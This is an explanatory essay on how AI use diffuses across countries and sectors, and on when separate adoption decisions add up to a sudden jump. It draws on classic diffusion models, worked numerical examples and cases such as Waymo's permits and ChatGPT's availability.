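# Does capable AI spread gradually or in jumps? Its diffusion across jurisdictions and sectors

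## What would gradual spread and sudden spread each look like?

The diffusion of artificial intelligence is the spread of its use among people, firms, places or countries. Economists have studied the diffusion of hybrid corn, electric motors and personal computers, and mostly found it slow. People disagree about how AI will spread. Its use may grow steadily, one place and one trade at a time. Or laws, professional rules and public distrust may hold it back for years, and it may then spread abruptly when the rules are relaxed and the distrust fades.

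Chatbots and driverless taxis start spreading under very different conditions. On 17 November 2026 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists 208 countries and territories where the company supports its chatbot. Driverless taxis have no such release day, and the laws that affect them differ between states. Pennsylvania legalised commercial automated vehicles, with or without a human driver, in November 2022 (Pennsylvania Department of Transportation, *Automated Vehicles*). Neighbouring New York requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle is moving (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*).

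Neither example fits exactly. OpenAI's list leaves out China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, as well as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The AI company Anthropic left out Canada when it opened its chatbot Claude to 95 countries some months after launch, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*. Pennsylvania's law did not by itself put driverless taxis on the road. In September 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, still lacked the state's permission to run cars without a person behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). A month later, PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026) reported that the company was still using safety drivers in Philadelphia and would give no date for removing them.

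### From invention to use

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that likens AI to electricity, distinguishes several stages that people lump together in ordinary speech. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language models that underlie chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product that people or firms can use. Adoption is one person's, team's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

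The stages happen at different speeds. A new chatbot can become available on hundreds of millions of devices in an afternoon, but its users still have to change how they work and learn where it fails. Many claims that AI spreads instantly describe its availability rather than its use.

Economists measure the arrival of a technology by its adoption lag, the time between its invention and its first use in a given country or sector. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Generative AI, which produces text and images, had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By this measure, ChatGPT arrived almost everywhere at once, though a single user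 is enough to end a country's adoption lag.

Intensity of use is the separate matter of how much people use a technology where it has already arrived. One can express it in years too. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, describe a usage lag: take a country's present level of use and ask how long ago the United States was at that level. Vietnam reached in 1994 the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. Arrival and intensity can even move in opposite directions. Over two centuries the adoption lags of rich and poor countries converged while their long-run levels of use drew apart, as Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*

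The usual picture of diffusion is the S-curve, a path of adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted one in 1957 to the share of Midwestern corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. In its standard logistic form, the share of adopters at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed and *a* shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which the curve reaches at *t* = −*a*/*b*. Getting from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes about 4.4/*b*, which is ten years if *b* is 0.44 a year and one year if *b* is 4.4.

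Gradual and sudden spread both produce S-curves, so an S-curve in the data doesn't show which one occurred. "Sudden" means fast compared with something, and for AI the most important comparison is probably with the time that workers, firms and governments need to respond.

The S-curve describes only how many potential adopters have started using a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies do not follow this logistic path once researchers also measure how intensively adopters use them.

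### What holds use back

A technology may go unused because it isn't good enough, because it doesn't pay, or because somebody forbids it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay has a good example of gradual spread. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then a prediction is too late to help.

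Early factory electrification is a case of the second. The motors worked, but for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station the gains hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners who electrified got little extra efficiency. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

New York City is an example of the third. The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026) reports that the city's transport department recorded no collisions while Waymo tested eight cars there with safety drivers, but the mayor still declined to renew the company's permit. Taxi drivers and labour unions had opposed the service.

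Real cases don't always fit into one category. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from state highways after traffic incidents, and the company stopped its freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). In that case, a doubt about quality became a legal barrier, and Waymo lost a permission it already had. It is still useful to distinguish the obstacles because they have different remedies. A better model removes the quality obstacle and a cheaper one may remove the cost obstacle, but both may do nothing about a legal one.

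Four further terms describe how these obstacles work in practice.

An adopter threshold is the level of benefit, or of use by others, at which a particular adopter switches. One person joins a messaging app when five friends have it, while a more reluctant person waits until their whole family uses it. Thresholds vary from person to person, which is one reason adoption tends to be spread out over time.

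A permission threshold is the point at which a law, regulator or professional body first allows a use that was forbidden or impossible to insure. When a town lifts a ban on Sunday shopping, for example, the shop, its staff and its customers are already there, so trade can start the next Sunday at close to full strength. Permission can also take more than one step. Pennsylvania's 2022 law still required each company to get certification from the state.

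Setup cost is the cost of starting service in one more place, regardless of the number of users there. A town that wants a swimming pool has to dig it whether 200 people come or 2,000. WIPO contrasts language models, which run over the existing internet, with electric cars, which need charging stations.

The deployment gap is the difference between what existing AI could do in a place or sector and what people use it for there. A small hotel might have software that could answer booking enquiries at midnight, but still leave them until the manager arrives at eight. The gap includes only tasks that AI could do well but that people don't use it for because doing so is too expensive or prohibited.

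That makes the gap hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. Epic's tool would have counted towards it because of its validation results. The Knight essay makes a similar point about exams. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, which reveals little about its ability to practise law. Today's systems are far stronger, but an exam score is still a poor guide to what would happen if a law firm's rules changed tomorrow. If AI would do badly at most of the tasks it does not yet do, removing the barriers to its use would not lead to a large increase in use.

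### One city and a hundred cities

Whether spread looks smooth or abrupt depends heavily on the unit observed. Suppose 100 cities of equal size each go from no driverless taxis to full service on a single day. Each city's chart is a step. If the opening dates fall evenly over ten years, the national chart rises by about ten cities a year and looks like a ramp. If most of the dates fall near the middle of the decade, it looks like an S-curve.

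Suppose that 60 of the cities are waiting for the same national law. On the day it takes effect, the national total rises by 60, though each city's chart has the same shape as before. A local step is an abrupt change in one place or profession. The total across all of them changes abruptly, or jumps, only if many local steps happen at nearly the same time or one happens in a place large enough to move the total alone.

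The spread of driverless taxis in the United States has so far looked more gradual than sudden. Waymo has to seek permission state by state and city by city, so service can start at different times in different places. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, 18 states allowed fully driverless commercial service, while bills had stalled in at least eight. American law leaves these decisions to states and cities, but a federal rule could change that.

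Fink and colleagues point out that diffusion in general happens at several scales at once, from the household to the international economy, and that decisions at one level affect the others. To say whether AI spread in a jump, one therefore has to specify both where one is looking and what one is counting.

The number of places served is the easiest measure of spread to count and the most likely to rise in steps. Waymo began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The count depends on where one draws the boundaries. Two months later, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, one of them the entire San Francisco Bay Area. Coverage can also grow after a city opens.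 In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), so a chart of area covered would show several steps where a chart of cities served shows one.

Trip counts measure actual use more closely. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to state regulator figures discussed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so total miles driven would overstate use by almost a factor of two.

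The spread of general-purpose AI is commonly measured by its number of users. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. It also estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

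AI's spread looks much smaller when measured by share of tasks or working hours than by number of users, and smaller still when measured by output. A survey from August 2024, now dated, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay uses these figures to question the popular comparison with personal computers, which reached 20% of American adults within three years of their first mass-market product, while generative AI reached 40% within two. The comparison leaves out hours of use and the fact that computers were expensive while chatbots could be free. Depending on the measure, AI may have spread faster than the personal computer or much more slowly.

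### The two views

The Knight essay takes the gradual view that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Each sector has to develop its own products, reorganise its work and learn from its mistakes, and sectors will do this at different speeds. AI methods may well improve suddenly, but output won't rise as quickly.

On the threshold view, AI becomes capable of useful work before it is allowed to do it, so places and professions where it is blocked accumulate uses that would work and be profitable immediately. When a barrier falls, use there rises quickly to the level the technology then supports, and the rise is larger the longer the barrier lasted. If many barriers share a cause, such as a national law, an insurer's policy or a swing in public opinion, they can fall together, and total use also jumps.

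Another argument for sudden change does not depend on permission. As AI becomes more general, a wide range of tasks might become automatable at about the same time. The Knight essay rejects this argument because a better method still has to become a product and then find users. This objection seems strong for hospitals and factories, but it is weaker where the model is nearly the whole product. For example, the essay acknowledges that language models have made a translation application almost trivial to build.

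If places allowed AI at dates scattered over many years, that would support the gradual view, especially if their laws were similar. So would use that kept rising slowly long after it was allowed. The threshold view requires use to stay flat for a long time while AI is demonstrably good enough and cheap enough, then rise rapidly soon after a rule changes. The most useful comparison is with places that never had the rule. If a place that starts late catches up with them in a fraction of the time they took, the rule probably held it back. Even that would only show a local jump. For total use to jump, places or professions that account for a large share of it would have to change within the same short period.

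The disagreement also matters for takeoff, which can mean either the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or the period in which its effects on the world surge. If barriers to adoption hold while ability grows, measured use could stay nearly flat through much of a takeoff in ability, and people tracking it would have little warning of a takeoff in effects.

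## When do many separate decisions add up to a jump?

Even a technology that would benefit nearly everyone takes time to spread, and models of diffusion differ mainly in how they explain the delay. *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a 1999 survey, describes two leading explanations. In epidemic models, people adopt late because they learn about the technology late. In probit models, firms adopt at different times because their goals and abilities differ, even if they all know about the technology. Sociologists added that people may wait for each other to adopt. All of these explanations can produce an S-curve, but they have different implications for when total use would jump.

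### Learning from other adopters

Griliches used the logistic curve for hybrid corn because it was convenient and fitted the data. As the economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out, Griliches gave no theoretical reason why farmers should follow it. The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed one in 1961, which was that news of a technology spreads like an infection. Suppose that a share *P* of farmers has adopted and that farmers meet at random. The chance that a meeting brings together an adopter and a non-adopter is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). If each such meeting has a fixed chance of converting the non-adopter, then

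d*P*/d*t* = *nP*(1 − *P*)

The solution is the logistic curve, and *n* sets how fast it rises. Growth is slow at first because few people can pass on the news, and slows again at the end because few people haven't heard it. But if *P* starts at zero, it stays at zero, so the equation can't explain the first adopter.

Frank Bass solved this problem in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a slightly different equation on eleven household products:

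d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which the remaining people adopt regardless of what others do, for example because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, is how much their adoption rate rises as *F* goes from zero to one. If *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.4, someone who has not yet adopted has roughly a 1% chance of doing so in a year at launch, and roughly a 21% chance once half of the eventual adopters have. When *p* is zero, the equation reduces to Mansfield's. When *q* is larger than *p*, sales rise to a peak and then fall. When *p* is larger, sales are highest at launch. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example of this second pattern.

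The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values for developed countries of 0.001 for *p* and 0.51 for *q*. With these values, a product takes about 8 years to reach 10% of its market and another 8.6 years to reach 90%. If *p* is raised to 0.03, the product reaches 10% in about the second year, but going from 10% to 90% still takes 7.4 years. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about how steep the rest of the curve will be. For adoption to go from 10% to 90% in one year, *q* would have to be more than eight times its average value.

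Past values of *p* and *q* may be a poor guide to AI. Lilien and colleagues warn that these values come from products that succeeded, so they make any new product look promising. The basic model also leaves out bad word of mouth and holds the number of eventual adopters fixed. A legal ban makes that number small, and its repeal can make it large overnight. Constant values of *p* and *q* cannot represent that change.

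### Waiting until it pays

David came to the subject by studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. News of Cyrus McCormick's reaper was spreading through the American Midwest before the Civil War, but David argued that hearing about it wasn't enough to make farmers buy one. A reaper cost the same however much it was used, while the labour it saved depended on how much grain a farmer had to cut. In a made-up example, a reaper that costs $30 a year and saves 50 cents an acre pays for itself only on farms with more than 60 acres of grain. If higher wages raise the saving to 75 cents an acre, the threshold falls to 40 acres. In David's account, farmers with the most grain bought first, and smaller farms followed as wages rose relative to the machine's cost and McCormick improved the design.

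David developed this into a general theory in *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*, which dates from 1969 but first appeared in a journal in 2025. Adopters have different costs and benefits, and each switches when its benefit exceeds its cost. Adoption spreads because changes in the technology or its price bring more adopters past their thresholds. This can happen even if everyone is well informed and nobody copies anyone else.

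In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for California's transport department, Gordon, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) applied David's approach to driverless cars. They expected early adopters to include richer people, people who have difficulty driving and long-distance freight companies, with others following as prices fell. They also noted that countries and regions that stand to gain from a technology are more likely to write rules that support it, so one can think of governments as having thresholds too.

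Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found evidence against the original reaper story. A surprisingly large number of small farmers were among the early buyers. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services also helped the machine spread quickly by letting farms too small to justify their own reaper use one. This evidence is consistent with the idea that adopters switch when it pays, but it shows that calculating each adopter's threshold in isolation can make adoption look further away than it is.

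We can't tell from the shape of an adoption curve whether people learned from others or waited until adopting was profitable. *Adoption Curves and Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2009) shows that adopters who ignore each other can still produce an exact logistic curve if their profits vary in the right way.

### One hundred invented jurisdictions

In an invented example, 100 jurisdictions of equal size each introduce an AI service as soon as its benefit exceeds the cost of introducing it. The costs are normally distributed (a bell curve) with a mean of 10. The benefit is the same everywhere, starts at zero and rises by 1 a year. For now, there are no legal bans, and no jurisdiction considers what the others do.

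After *t* years the number of adopters is

100 × Φ((*t* − 10)/*s*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the costs, called the spread below, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a spread of 3, the tenth jurisdiction adopts after about 6.2 years and the ninetieth after about 13.8, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 7.7 years. Even the busiest year adds only 13 jurisdictions. With a spread of 0.5, the same climb takes about 1.3 years, and the busiest year adds 68.

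In general the climb takes 2.56 × *s*/*g* years, where *g* is the yearly rise in the benefit. Doubling how fast the technology improves therefore shortens the climb as much as halving the differences between jurisdictions. Fast progress in AI could speed up adoption even if jurisdictions stayed as different as they are now, provided that they are waiting for better AI.

### Waiting for each other

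In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions whose costs or benefits depend on how many others have made them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also considered innovations such as birth control in Korean villages, where women might wait for some of their neighbours to try it.

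Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Two people are now rioting, which brings in the next, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person. This small change in one person's threshold would reduce the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

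More generally, if *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part. Granovetter calculated this stopping point for 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just above that value, it jumps to nearly 100.

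Adopters with similar thresholds can move in a rush or not at all, depending on whether anything gets the first few to move. In the example of the jurisdictions, smaller differences between them always make adoption climb more steeply, because the benefit keeps rising until it is enough for even the most typical one. In Granovetter's crowd, no outside change makes joining more attractive, so if everyone's threshold is close to 25, nobody starts.

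Granovetter's result may also be more fragile than it looks. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the bell-curve case at the critical point, but gave people a chance of acting against their thresholds, averaging about 3%. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the simulated crowds reached nearly full participation. With the added randomness, all of them did so within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and others could then follow. Crowds of 1,000 took no more than ten steps, while the outcome for groups of ten remained unpredictable.

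The length of a step in these simulations depends on who is deciding. A step might be a day for users of an app, so a stalled cascade would soon restart, but 25 steps would take 25 years for legislatures that meet once a year. A stalled cascade is therefore much more likely to restart by chance among consumers than among a few dozen governments.

Brock and Durlauf found another way mutual influence can cause a jump. In their model, people look ahead and choose the best date to adopt. More able people gain more from the technology, so they should adopt first. But if profits depend strongly on how many others have adopted, the ablest would prefer to wait until others have. They can't both go first and wait for the rest, so in equilibrium a whole block of people can adopt at the same moment. Brock and Durlauf also suggest checking data for a group with apparent advantages that adopts later than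 a group without them. Under fairly mild assumptions, that shouldn't happen if everyone decides alone, so it would be a sign of mutual influence. However, weaker influence may produce neither a jump nor this reversed order, so the absence of both doesn't show that people decided alone.

Suppose the 100 jurisdictions also imitate each other, so that each adoption adds 0.05 to the benefit everywhere else, perhaps because it reassures regulators in other places. With a spread of 3, the climb from 10% to 90% shortens from 7.7 years to 3.7 but remains smooth. If each adoption adds 0.1 instead, the total rises gradually to about 23 jurisdictions after five and a half years. It then jumps to about 95 without any further improvement in the technology, as fast as the jurisdictions can react to each other. A jump occurs once the combined influence of all 100 is more than about 2.5 times the spread,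 which means 0.075 per adopter with a spread of 3 but only 0.0125 with a spread of 0.5.

Influence can also reduce adoption. Granovetter describes a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people drop out and others follow them. Gordon and colleagues mention that the Three Mile Island accident slowed the spread of nuclear power. If a serious failure in one jurisdiction lowers the perceived benefit of AI in all the others, close links between them could make total adoption fall abruptly.

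### Adding a legal ban

In the next case, jurisdictions do not imitate each other, and one law bans the service in all 100. The technology keeps improving during the ban. When the ban ends, every jurisdiction whose benefit already exceeds its cost adopts at once. The table shows how many do.

| Benefit when the ban ends | Adopt at once if the spread is 3 | Adopt at once if the spread is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
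| 7 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 13 | 84 | 100 |
| 16 | 98 | 100 |

84 jurisdictions adopt on the same day if the spread is 3 and the benefit is 13. Without the ban, they would have adopted over more than a decade. Most of the remaining 16 follow within three years as the benefit keeps rising. The technology improves at the same rate throughout, but an observer who looked only at the adoption figures would see no adoption for 13 years and then near-universal use, and might conclude that the technology had suddenly become good.

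The outcome is very different if each jurisdiction has its own ban and the bans end independently. Suppose that from year 13 each remaining ban has a 10% chance of ending in any given year. On average, about 9 jurisdictions adopt in the first year. It takes nearly seven years for half to adopt and about 22 years for 90 to adopt. Adoption jumps in each of the 100 jurisdictions when its ban ends, but the total rises without a jump. It grows fastest at the start and then slows, so it doesn't follow an S-curve.

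David notes that if Griliches had added up his hybrid corn figures for all the states, the combined curve would have been much more drawn out than the separate ones, because farmers in some states began to use the seed later than others. Someone who saw only the combined curve might wrongly infer from its gentle slope that the seed was not very profitable.

Limited supply can also turn a jump into a gradual rise. In the earlier example, a single law ends when the benefit is 13. If suppliers can open only 12 jurisdictions a year, the 84 that want the service immediately take seven years to get it. By then almost all of the other 16 want it too, so the total keeps rising in a straight line. Measured use looks as gradual as it would have with no ban, even though permission and most of the demand came all at once.

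### Four conditions for a jump in the total

A jump in the total is more likely when there are similar thresholds, a shared trigger or strong imitation, a large deployment gap, and spare capacity to supply. Only spare capacity is necessary in every case. With a spread of 0.5, adoption is abrupt even though there is no ban behind which a deployment gap could build up. Adoption is also abrupt with a spread of 3, where jurisdictions are quite different, when a common ban ends.

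Similar thresholds are hard to identify in advance, because a threshold can't be observed until somebody crosses it. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. For example, a count of the countries that allow driverless taxis doesn't distinguish between a country that would allow them after seeing one neighbour succeed and a country that is firmly opposed.

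News, like a change in the law, can prompt many people to adopt a technology at once. In the drought of 1936, hybrid corn yielded much more than ordinary corn. Brock and Durlauf cite historical research finding that the news spread rapidly among farmers and demand for the seed surged. They point out that this would look like a jump in the data even if no farmer benefited from others adopting the seed. Uncertainty over which version of a technology will win can also lead people to adopt at the same time. *Models of technology diffusion* describes models in which adopters herd once one variant comes out ahead.

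The jump is smaller when fewer jurisdictions share the trigger. If only 30 of the 100 invented jurisdictions have the same ban, repealing it when the benefit is 13 adds about 25 adopters instead of 84. Imitation could bring in the rest, but only if each adopter's influence on the others is large compared with the differences between them.

The deployment gap grows only while the barrier holds and the technology gets better or cheaper, and it grows unevenly. In the example with a spread of 3, keeping the ban until the benefit is 13 instead of 10 increases the jump by 34 jurisdictions, but keeping it until the benefit is 16 adds only another 14, because by then almost everyone who could want the service already does. A longer ban might still lead each jurisdiction to use the service more intensively once it is legal, which a count of adopters would not measure.

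Capacity depends on what suppliers have to provide. A chatbot company needs computing power, which it can direct to users in many places, whereas a driverless-taxi company needs vehicles and depots in each city. Suppliers can also invest in advance if they expect a barrier to fall. That would make a jump more feasible but leave them with idle capacity if the barrier stayed up.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, modelled technologies that each grow along a logistic curve, with a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. They then added supply, demand and investment. When investment or diffusion between technologies was too high, the model produced chaotic booms and busts. The model is theoretical, and they matched its busts to trading in digital collectibles rather than to AI, so it is weak evidence that AI will follow the same path. But it does show that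 a rapid rise in use need not level off neatly at a ceiling. Roman and Bertolotti also note that few studies have modelled the spread of AI quantitatively, so most of what one can say about the conditions for a jump in AI use comes from models of other things.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

The models so far describe how fast a technology would spread. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider how fast a technology such as generative AI should spread if it can raise growth in every sector but might turn out to be dangerous.

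In their model, each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they go on causing damage indefinitely. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that there won't be one.

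In the simplest version, where the two technologies would produce equal output at equal quality, a planner who cares about the whole of society should switch a sector when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *h*)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The damage is *d* times that new-technology output, *ρ* is the discount rate on future losses, and *g* and *h* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

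This is a threshold model like David's, in which expected harm is the main factor weighing against adoption. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first. More dangerous sectors should follow as *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the best adoption path is gradual and convex, meaning it starts slowly and then accelerates.

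They illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. With those values, about 3% of sectors switch in the first 20 years under their formula, 29% by year 30 and 78% by year 40. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

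A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. First, faster growth also makes the possible damage grow faster. In the formula, the last term becomes very large as *h* approaches *ρ*. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

Private firms would move faster than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. They might also switch in the wrong order. The paper's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct both the speed and the order, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the damages to set it.

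These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The path is gradual because sectors differ. If every sector faced the same damage and gained the same benefit, the planner would wait and then have them all adopt the technology on the same day. Whether adoption accelerates depends on how the sectors differ. An appendix shows that when they vary in how much they gain instead of in how much harm they could do, learning can favour a path that starts fast and slows down. The paper also finds that if damage doesn't increase with the technology's capability, faster growth should lead to faster adoption after all.

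The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. This seems doubtful for AI, since people discover many failures only by using a system. The paper acknowledges that early adoption might help people learn or might add to the risk, and it leaves experiments in a few sectors to future work. The model also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the paper's illustration. It is therefore of little use for analyzing an AI takeoff in which output grows many times faster than it does today.

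One policy they consider, which they call a regulatory sandbox, could produce a jump. The government lets less dangerous sectors adopt freely but bars the others until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage. But by the time the restriction ends, some of the barred firms want the technology, and those firms can all adopt it on the same day.

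## How long have new technologies taken to reach other countries and industries?

Most major technologies of the past two centuries reached the average country decades after their invention, although the delay has shrunk a great deal. The best-known estimate of the average delay is Comin and Hobijn's 45 years. People sometimes use this figure to predict how long AI will take to spread, but it isn't a simple average of recorded dates, and whether it suits that use depends on what it measures.

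### Inferring a date of arrival

Many countries have no good record of when the first steamship or telephone was used there. They have better records of how much they used a technology later, such as the tonnage of their steamships or the electricity they generated. Comin and Hobijn worked backwards from these records to estimate when each technology arrived.

In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, because each new version of it adds a lot when there are few others. Growth then slows towards a steady long-run rate. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the logarithm of use in year *t* is

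ln *m*(*t*) = *h* + *gt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *h* is the height of the curve, *g* is the long-run growth rate, *c* is the strength of the early burst and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The growth rate in year *t* is *g* + *c*/(*t* − *T*), so the burst adds ten times as much to growth five years after arrival as it does after fifty. If one country's growth exceeds the long-run rate by half as much as another's, it got the technology twice as long ago. The height doesn't affect the estimated date, so a country with very few ships can still have a short lag.

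The first American patent for a steamboat, for example, dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimated from the bend in each country's tonnage curve that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These estimates put the lag after the patent at 25 years for the United States and 171 years for Nigeria.

These dates can be wrong by several years. The method puts the telephone's arrival in at least one country several years before Alexander Graham Bell invented it, and Comin and Hobijn accept estimates up to ten years before a technology's invention. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but kept only the 836 that gave plausible and precise results. Some of the excluded pairs had noisy data or records that began long after the technology arrived. In some African countries that had gone through decolonisation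 or civil war, growth in use sped up over time instead of slowing down, which the model does not allow.

### Shorter lags for newer technologies

Technologies have differed enormously in how long they took to spread. The figures in the table come from a 2008 draft of the study, which put the overall average at 47 years.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
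|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 56 to 179 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 8 to 100 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 25 to 74 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 19 to 67 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 10 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 to 11 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country shrank by an average of 4.3 years for every ten years later that the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology didn't start it. Comin and Hobijn note that it can't go on forever. Extending it from the internet's eight-year lag would give a lag of zero for anything invented after about 2002.

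Fink and colleagues, in their study for WIPO, extended this line of work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years. They estimate that a technology invented 50 years later than another takes about 46% less time to reach developing economies and 29% less to reach advanced ones.

The newest mobile networks arrived quickly, with average lags of 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G. But solar power took 56 years, electric cars 37 and wind power 23, so recently invented technologies don't always arrive quickly.

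Part of this contrast comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when it was already a finished product. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973 and solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954. A prototype can't spread until it becomes a product people can afford, so the lags for electric cars and solar power include the years that took. Generative AI likewise has a lag of days in most countries if counted from the release of ChatGPT, and of more than sixty years if counted from the first artificial neural networks.

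### Early arrival and light use

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that adoption lags converged while intensity of use diverged. In terms of the equation above, they dated a technology's arrival from the bend in a country's curve and measured intensity from the curve's height.

On their fitted trend, after allowing for the effect of income on demand, non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries do, and one invented in 1980 about 25% as intensively. There is a lot of variation around this trend. They also estimate that differences in adoption lags account for much of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity account for the gap's growth in the twentieth.

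Personal computers had an average adoption lag of only 14 years. Yet according to *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), about a third of countries in the early 2000s used fewer computers per head than the United States had in 1981, the year IBM introduced its first PC. Delays in use could be even longer for older technologies. In 1970, the number of cars per head in 32 of the 112 countries with data was around or below the US level of 1908, the year Ford sold its first Model T.

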